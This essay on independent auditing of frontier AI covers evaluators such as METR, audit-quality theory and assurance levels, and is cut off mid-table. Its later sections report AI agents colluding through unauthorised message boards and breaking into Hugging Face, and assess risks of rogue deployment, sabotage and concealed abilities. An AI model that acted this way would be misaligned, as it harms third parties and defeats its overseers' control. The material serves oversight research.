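# Building an organisation that audits AI: credibility, independence and the careers that lead there

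## What is an AI auditing organisation, and which ones exist?

An AI auditing organisation is an outside body that checks an AI company's claims about the safety and security of its systems and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on. Accountants do this for company finances, and testing laboratories do it for household goods. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes AI auditing, gives the example of vacuum cleaners. Independent laboratories test parts such as the battery against safety standards, so buyers don't have to take the maker's word that the vacuum cleaner won't catch fire.

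*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the outside checks on leading AI companies as of December 2025. It concluded that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, only a growing field of partial checks that could become the basis for it. The paper's 48 authors include staff of several bodies that do such checks, so some of them have an interest in the field's growth. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

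### Audit, evaluation and assurance

Suppose an AI company states that its new model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack. An *evaluation* tests what the model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give it a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An *audit* is a structured check of the company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion. The auditor would want the test results and would also ask who chose the tasks, whether the tested model was the one on sale, and who in the company can overrule a bad result. *Assurance* is the justified confidence that the audit gives to people who cannot check these things themselves, such as a hospital that wants to buy the model or an insurer pricing the risk.

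Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues extend "evaluation" to cover measurements of the organisation as well as the model. They use "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They write about *frontier AI*, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. For an audit of a frontier company, they also require deep and secure access to non-public information from documents, logs, staff and the inner workings of the model. They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm without reaching the public, for example if someone steals it or the company uses it internally with weak controls.

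Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a discipline that dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors report directly to the board and, in principle, may examine anything in the company. An internal audit team at an AI company might list everyone with access to an unreleased model, compare the list with the company's rules, and report any discrepancies to the board.

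A *third-party auditor* is neither part of the audited company nor one of its customers or suppliers. In 2025, for example, the research non-profit METR reviewed the methods and evidence behind a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The evidence included test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

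An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily a third-party audit, because a company can outsource its internal audit entirely, as Gomez and colleagues point out. The outside firm then works for the board as a supplier, and the public may never see what it found. Internal auditors tend to have more access than external ones but less credibility. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives one reason in its early statement of purpose, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*: internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid being seen as slowing them down. An external auditor can also compare several companies, while competition and antitrust concerns limit an internal team to its own.

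### The test of GPT-4, and why METR would not call it an audit

Academics and interest groups were auditing algorithms long before anyone set up an organisation to audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues describe this earlier work as influential but ad hoc. Researchers who use only what the public can see don't need permission, which makes such audits much easier to do at scale. But these audits can miss what isn't public, including models that a company uses only in-house.

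Specialist organisations arrived with large language models. ARC Evals began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and later became independent as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to the *METR* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In March 2023 the team published an account of its work with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Among other abilities, the team was interested in autonomous replication, which means a model copying itself to other servers and obtaining more computing power without human help. AI companies later promised the White House that they would test for this ability, and METR lists that promise among the results of its work.

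In 2024 METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct people who took its work for auditing. It wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that those exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations. Its reasons are a good guide to the difference between a test and an audit.

METR did this work under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. However good the testing was, it gave the public no assurance, because outsiders would have depended on the company to disclose anything alarming.

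METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and it did not let the testers fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and both improvements were relevant to the abilities being tested. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in its system card (the document a company publishes alongside a model), and said that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. Testing under these limits could have revealed a danger but could not have ruled one out.

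Finally, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. This seems the weakest of METR's reasons. A financial auditor cannot stop a company from trading either, but the audit is still useful because investors read its conclusion. Secrecy and limited access are more serious problems because together they leave outsiders without a sound conclusion to read.

Auditors also face an obstacle that METR did not list. They need a claim or a standard to check against, and Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies had seldom made claims specific enough to verify. The companies' statements about how well their safeguards work were often vague, and their safety policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk.

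METR's top priority then was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to build test procedures that a government, a company's own staff or some other third party could run. It still does not lead with the word "auditor" when describing itself. It now says it is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It does measurement research, runs evaluations, investigates incidents and publishes risk assessments. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer and three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involved. It still presents this work partly as a way to pilot arrangements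 for third-party evaluators.

Some newer projects come much closer to auditing than the GPT-4 test did. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. Brundage and colleagues recount that, for one analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, whereas ARC Evals had no comparable standing in 2023.

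### How the field grew

Apollo Research, which announced itself on 30 May 2023 according to EA Forum's *standards and regulation* index, was less shy of the word. It set out to be an external auditor from the start, with a first focus on models that might deceive their developers. Apollo Research sorted audits into five kinds:

- evaluations of AI systems
- audits of how a company designs its training runs
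- audits of plans for deployment
- security audits
- governance audits, which look at the institutions themselves

Under this usage, a model evaluation is a kind of audit, so the GPT-4 exercise would have counted as one. METR's stricter usage seems better for anyone who has to rely on the result, because a reader who sees "audited" on a report will assume the auditor had adequate access and was free to publish, and a model evaluation doesn't guarantee either.

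Governments have built their own testing bodies. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The American body has been less stable. In June 2025, when it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Secretary gave it the job of writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST, the US standards agency that housed it. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

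An international network of government institutes has had ten members, nine countries and the European Union, since November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The network completed its first guidance on best practice, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), in July 2026. UK AISI (2026) says such guidance supports the growing number of third-party evaluators, so the government institutes now help other testers as well as testing models themselves.

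The private evaluators began to organise in public in December 2025, when eight of them founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The founders included METR, the research lab Transluce, the think tank RAND, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, its announcement of the launch event in San Diego, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency. All the founding members are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

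One founding member, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), does not sell audits. Brundage co-founded the institute, which launched publicly on 15 January 2026 to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. He told Kahn that AVERI was a think tank and was not trying to win large companies as customers, and that existing audit and testing firms or new start-ups could do the auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute plans some pilot audits to show that such auditing is feasible, but will leave it to others to do it at scale.

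### Who checks what today

The bodies now at work fall into four types. The examples below are a selection.

| Type | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | METR | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents |
| Non-profit | SecureBio | Whether models add to biological risks |
| Company | Irregular | Whether models can carry out cyberattacks |
| Company | Gray Swan | Whether users can break through a model's safeguards |
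| Government institute | UK AISI | Models before release, especially for risks to national security |
| Government institute | CAISSI (US) | Models before release; it also works on voluntary standards |
| Professional audit firm | Schellman | Cybersecurity and other technology controls; AI assurance under accreditation |
| Professional audit firm | A-LIGN | Technology companies' security controls |

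Unlike the other organisations, the professional firms specialise in auditing but are new to frontier AI. Leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors to check their controls against schemes such as SOC 2, an American framework for how firms protect customers' data, or the international standard ISO 27001. These are audits in the ordinary sense, with written criteria and a formal result, but a company can pass one even if its model could help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues judge that outside checks on AI-specific security problems, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, are far less developed.

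These firms want AI auditing work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) wrote about the White House agreement as head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN called for rules on auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both firms have a commercial stake in the rules they discuss. The specialist evaluators, by contrast, know the models well but mostly test one kind of danger at a time, often in a few weeks or days, under confidential contracts. In the interview with Kahn, Brundage suggests combining people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm and an AI safety non-profit on one team, perhaps with an academic.

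As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and of no third-party testing of a Chinese model before its release.

The field is also tiny. The same paper estimated that probably only a few hundred full-time employees are dedicated to testing the safety of frontier AI, concentrated in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The estimate was based on public information: between 21 and 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI, and a US centre with far fewer resources than the British one. It is rough and leaves out the large workforce of the professional audit firms. METR at least has the means to grow, as it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In November 2026 its website named 25 technical and seven operations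 staff, besides its leaders and policy team, which suggests a headcount still within or close to the paper's January range.

Brundage and colleagues think a field of this size could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance if it drew on academics and existing firms. It could not meet demand if every developer asked for the highest level.

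## What makes an auditor's conclusion worth believing?

People who rely on an audit usually can't check the company's work or the auditor's. Economists have studied this problem in financial auditing for decades. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Initial review of relevant academic literature* (Beattie, 2012) separates actual quality, the true probability, from perceived quality, the market's estimate of it.

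*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts still disagree about what audit quality means. But DeAngelo's definition carries over well to AI because it separates two ways an audit can fail. The auditor may miss a flaw, or may find it and not report it.

Competence and access determine how likely the auditor is to find a flaw. An auditor that doesn't know how to draw out a model's hacking skills will miss them, and a skilled one may miss them too if it can only use the public version. Independence determines whether the auditor reports the flaw, since it may lose a client or future access by doing so. Contracts matter too, because even a willing auditor can't report a flaw if it has promised secrecy, as METR had over GPT-4.

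Discovery and reporting also affect each other. An auditor who dreads giving bad news can avoid having any by not looking very hard.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 AI companies each claim that their safeguards work, but 20% of them, or 200, have a serious flaw. An auditor checks them all and never raises a false alarm. It finds 60% of the flaws, or 120, but reports only half of those, or 60. The other 140 flawed companies get clean reports, as do the 800 sound ones. So 140 of the 940 clean reports, or about 15%, are wrong.

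In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit, *d* the chance that the auditor finds an existing flaw, and *r* the chance that it reports a flaw it has found, then:

P(flaw | clean report) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)]

This is Bayes' rule with DeAngelo's two probabilities put in. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, used a version with a single probability of missing an error. They ruled out false alarms by assuming that an auditor who sees signs of an error keeps testing until it knows whether the error is real. With *p* at 20%, the formula gives:

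| Flaws the auditor finds | Found flaws it reports | Share of all flaws reported | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 95% | 57% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 2% |

Improving only an auditor's ability to find flaws, or only its ability to report them, leaves a lot of risk. An auditor that found every flaw but reported only half of them would still leave an 11% chance of an unreported flaw.

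The last column also makes the weakest auditor look better than it is. About 85% of its clean reports are correct, but mostly because 80% of the companies were sound to begin with. It catches only 30% of flaws. Simunic and Stein similarly distinguish the credibility of a company's audited statements, which depends on everything known about the company, from the credibility of the auditor, which depends only on the power of its tests.

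The reader's initial estimate of the risk also matters. Someone who thinks half of these companies have a serious flaw should still put the chance of a flaw at 41% after a clean report from the weakest auditor, and at 9% after one from the strongest. Simunic and Stein therefore expect people to want a more credible auditor when they think errors are more likely or would cost them more.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

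*Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, requires auditors of listed American companies to be independent in two senses. An auditor has *independence in fact* if its state of mind is objective and unbiased. It has *independence in appearance* if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would accept that it can judge impartially, so unreasonable or uninformed suspicion is not enough to disqualify it.

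The SEC requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance, because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly and their confidence depends largely on what they can see. It quotes the US Supreme Court's warning that an audit might lose its value if investors saw the auditor as the client's advocate.

The worked example shows that an auditor's honesty does readers little good if they have reason to doubt it. Suppose an auditor finds 95% of flaws and would report 95% of those, but its ties to the company lead readers to expect it to report only half. Given what they know, readers should assume a 12% chance of a flaw after a clean report, when the true figure is 2%.

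IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, lists five threats to independence. Each has an obvious counterpart in AI:

- **Self-interest:** the auditor owns shares in the AI company.
- **Self-review:** the auditor helped to design the safeguards it is now checking.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor has agreed to defend the company in court or before a legislature.
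- **Familiarity:** the auditor is too close to the company's staff to doubt them.
- **Intimidation:** the company threatens to drop the auditor if it asks for more time.

An impartial outside reviewer can sometimes reduce such a threat to an acceptable level. No safeguard is enough for some other threats, such as a financial interest in a client, which the international standards forbid auditors to hold.

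An auditor can have an excellent reputation with AI companies and a poor one with their critics. A company's staff see the auditor at work and learn whether it is technically able and can keep a secret. Beattie notes that managers also care about responsiveness and what other services the auditor offers. A good reputation with the company is useful because a company that trusts an auditor will probably show it more.

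Sceptics care whether the auditor would publish something the company wanted to hide. Praise from the company is no evidence that it would, and may even count against the auditor. Simunic and Stein argue that managers buy credibility solely to influence outsiders, who judge it by the auditor's name because they can't watch the audit. So an AI auditor should treat its reputation with sceptics as its product, and its reputation with the company as a means of getting access.

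In theory, fear of losing this reputation keeps auditors honest. DeAngelo argued that a firm with many clients has more to lose from covering up for one of them. There is some evidence that damage to an auditor's reputation from one client affects its other clients. LaPlante (2007) reports that when the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron broke, the share prices of other companies audited by Andersen, Enron's auditor, fell.

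But the punishment is uneven. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that auditors tended to lose market share after private lawsuits, but found no evidence that they did after action by the SEC. The theory seems weaker still for frontier AI, where an auditor has only a handful of possible clients and so few others to lose.

### Building a track record without visible failures

Mistakes in financial auditing often come to light. A company may have to correct its published accounts, and such a restatement may be the most readily available sign of a poor audit, according to the auditors and investors whom Christensen et al. (2016) surveyed. But an AI auditor may miss a catastrophic flaw without anyone finding out, because nobody exploits the flaw or the company replaces the model before it causes harm.

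A spotless record therefore does little to distinguish a strong auditor from a weak one. Suppose that one missed flaw in twenty leads to a visible disaster, and that two auditors each carry out 20 audits, with a 20% chance of a flaw in each audit. The weakest auditor in the table would have an 87% chance of finishing without a visible disaster, and the strongest a 98% chance.

An auditor can build a better record out of work that others can check:

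- **Published methods.** Readers can judge whether the tests were capable of finding the flaw. UK AISI describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators state what a test is for and how it works, but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues also suggest registering the questions, measures and pass marks before the results are in, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.
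- **Signed conclusions.** A named person who answers for the result has more to lose from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from finance that audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.
- **Repeat audits by others.** The auditor should keep records from which another team could repeat the work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sends experienced former auditors to inspect past audits. Aobdia considers a serious finding by these inspectors a strong and precise sign of poor work, because it doesn't depend on how good the client's accounts were to begin with. An inspector could judge an AI audit in the same way, without waiting for a disaster.
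- **Admitted errors.** An auditor who publishes its own mistakes, at some cost to itself, is probably more willing to publish a client's. METR did something similar when it told people to stop crediting it with an audit of GPT-4.

Methods and repeat audits mostly show how well an auditor finds flaws. The best evidence that it reports them is an unwelcome finding it has already published. However, Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before a report comes out, so a diligent auditor's reports could show as few problems as a timid one's. An auditor can avoid this by also listing the problems that the company fixed before publication.

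### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other fields already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. A level describes how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

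| Level | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

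At **AAL-1**, the auditor tests several versions of one system through an interface that the company provides, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also sees a limited number of internal documents and interviews key staff. It takes most of the company's statements at face value, including those about how the company trained the model. It can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It would miss abilities that take great skill to draw out, and anything the company set out to hide. Some other fields would not call this an audit.

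At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It gets partial access to the model's inner workings, reads unredacted safety arguments, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and confirms that the tested model is the one in use. It still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody is deceiving it. An audit at this level can detect sloppiness or selective reporting, but it could miss a sophisticated fraud or a secret training run.

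**AAL-3.** The auditor has full access to all the company's models, may examine any system or decision, and monitors the company continuously for years. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. The auditor trusts its monitoring tools to work as intended, and readers have to trust that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Such an audit should expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high.

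**AAL-4** audits are meant to give confidence that would hold up even against a rich and determined cheat, as in the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and check logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The teams still have to trust that long-studied encryption methods have no unknown weakness and that the company hasn't invented a completely new way to cheat. Audits at this level could check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

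Only AAL-1 was available when the scale appeared. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect companies' secrets. With the methods of the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That order seems sensible, but it means the public will, for now, mostly get audits that depend on the company being honest.

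### The expectations gap

Accountants use the term *expectations gap* for the difference between what the public thinks an audit proves and what it does prove. An auditor who approves a company's accounts expresses confidence that they give a fair picture in all material respects. Many people take this to mean that the business is healthy and nobody is stealing from it.

In *The Evolution of Audit Reporting*, Carmichael and Winters (1982) compare the auditor's words to a powerful drug whose limits and side effects users should understand.

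The public sometimes expects too much of audits, but an auditor can also use that complaint to hide poor work. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes allegations against audit firms in a lawsuit and a congressional report, including that senior partners campaigned to keep a bank as a client. The bank failed weeks after a clean audit. The failure alone doesn't show that the audit was bad, because a bank can have accurate accounts and still be about to fail.

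In AI the gap is likely to be wide, because "the company passed an audit" can mean many things. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the part it examined but the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses in-house.

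The conclusion can also go out of date within days if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. When an auditor reports that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability after three weeks of testing, a reader may take this as evidence that the ability doesn't exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find the ability if the model had it.

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state what the auditor examined and left out, any access the company refused, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations. They would also make each certificate conditional on details such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when these change significantly.

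### Do audits reassure people without informing them?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a problem with auditing that clearer reports would not solve. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) examines how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to areas such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can't inspect everything, so they tend to check an organisation's own systems of control, and the organisation responds by building systems that are easy to audit. It produces policies, minutes and sign-offs, and the auditor confirms that they exist. The public is reassured, although nobody has looked closely at the quality of the work itself. When something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

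This could happen in AI, where a company could have a well-documented committee for approving new models that never rejects one. Brundage and colleagues, who share some of this worry, warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise and that auditors can easily drift towards what is easiest to read instead of what is most dangerous. Apollo Research says the limits of its own field include false confidence and "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. It adds that companies may tune their systems to pass the audit.

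Apollo Research replies that an audit doesn't have to catch every flaw to reduce risk, and that several independent audits catch more than a single audit does. In the worked example, clean reports from two of the weakest auditors would lower the chance of a flaw from 15% to 11% if their failures were unrelated. If both auditors used the same tests or feared the same client, the second report would add much less.

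Defenders of auditing can also point to the alternative, in which companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised this standard practice.

I find this comparison insufficient as an answer to Power, because people already discount a company's praise of itself.

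If a clean report from a weak audit lowers the chance that a model has a serious flaw from 20% to 15%, a hospital that would have refused to buy the model at 20% should still refuse. The audit does no harm if the hospital knows it was weak. But if the hospital takes the report as proof and buys the model, it is worse off than if there had been no audit. Power's objection is therefore strongest against auditors who don't publish enough for readers to estimate what their audits could have missed.

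## How do access and contracts limit what an auditor can say?

An AI company decides who may audit it, what the auditor sees and for how long, and it often has a say in what the auditor publishes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR had no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The comparison fails on this point, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

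Companies can also deliver less than they promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

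Public promises still have some force, since people would notice if Anthropic removed METR now. But a company can keep evaluators on its premises while restricting what they learn and what they may tell others.

### What each kind of access allows

With *black-box* access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as a customer would. If the model carries out a cyberattack in a test, the auditor has shown that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or a different tool might have worked.

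*Grey-box* access adds a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to words it didn't choose. Access to the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers also counts as grey-box if ordinary users see only a summary.

With *white-box* access, the auditor can study the model's weights and inner computations. The auditor can also train the model further, which may bring out an ability it doesn't normally show. METR's predecessor couldn't train GPT-4 further in 2023. Failing to find an ability is stronger evidence that it is absent when the auditor has white-box access, although it still isn't proof.

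*Outside-the-box* access covers sources beyond the model, such as training records, internal test results, safety plans, and the staff who know how the company built the model. An auditor needs this access to judge the company as well as the model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates what outside-the-box access can add. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. It shared unredacted drafts, a critique by its own internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it expected its conclusions to rest on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that METR's interface showed the model's full reasoning.

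In one of its answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably not have discovered this by prompting the model.

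METR had less success checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR completed only one such interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. Much of the review therefore relied on Anthropic's own statements, as Brundage and colleagues would expect at their lowest level of assurance.

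### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust.

The work had four steps:

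1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval.

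The last step improved on some earlier agreements, under which METR had to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. This time no company could veto the public report. METR also looked at each company's internal use of AI over a period, instead of testing a single model around its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, and says METR's access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

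In a footnote to the risk report, METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The public could not have distinguished a company that left from one that had never taken part.

The worked example in the previous section can illustrate the effect of silent exits. Its strongest auditor checks 1,000 companies, 200 of them flawed, and would report flaws at about 180. If all 180 leave before publication, the public sees 820 clean reports and no bad ones. About 2% of the clean reports are wrong, the same as before. But suppose that another 1,000 companies, 200 of them flawed, never had an audit. The 180 join this group of companies without a report, and the chance that a company in the group has a flaw rises from 20% to 32%. Readers who don't know about the exits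 have no reason to adjust their estimate.

The effect is worse for a report that gives one verdict on a whole industry, as METR's does. If the company with the weakest controls drops out, the remaining evidence makes the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these removals individually.

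METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

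An auditor should leave out claims it can't defend, whether or not they offend anyone. The lack of comparisons is a more serious loss. A customer choosing between two of these companies would learn little about which is safer, and a company with poor controls would suffer no more embarrassment than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour lets readers allow for the pressure it was under, but they can't tell how much that pressure changed the report.

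### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought METR into its investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe the terms of their visit in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

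OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a cache that the agents had used as a message board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

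At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way can show how the attackers behaved, but it is a poor guide to how many other agents stayed out of the attack. After METR noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the team could use them to estimate that over 90% of the agents already active on the board had joined the attack. Both the auditor's freedom to criticise the sample and OpenAI's willingness to fix it helped here.

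OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones on that list, and OpenAI had asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

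The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes was also out of scope, so METR could report that about 700 agents had attacked another company, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to prevent it. METR also didn't see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication or check its claims. Readers might think METR had vouched for OpenAI's account, because the report mentions that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis.

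OpenAI could also redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. METR says it knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and that this influenced its editing and redaction decisions.

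### Five engagements compared

METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were more critical than the one in 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR thought Anthropic was probably right that catastrophic risk from its models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

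On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Engagement | What METR could see | Company's power over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Review before publication | Sabotage risk low |
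| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and other non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave | Small rogue deployments plausible |
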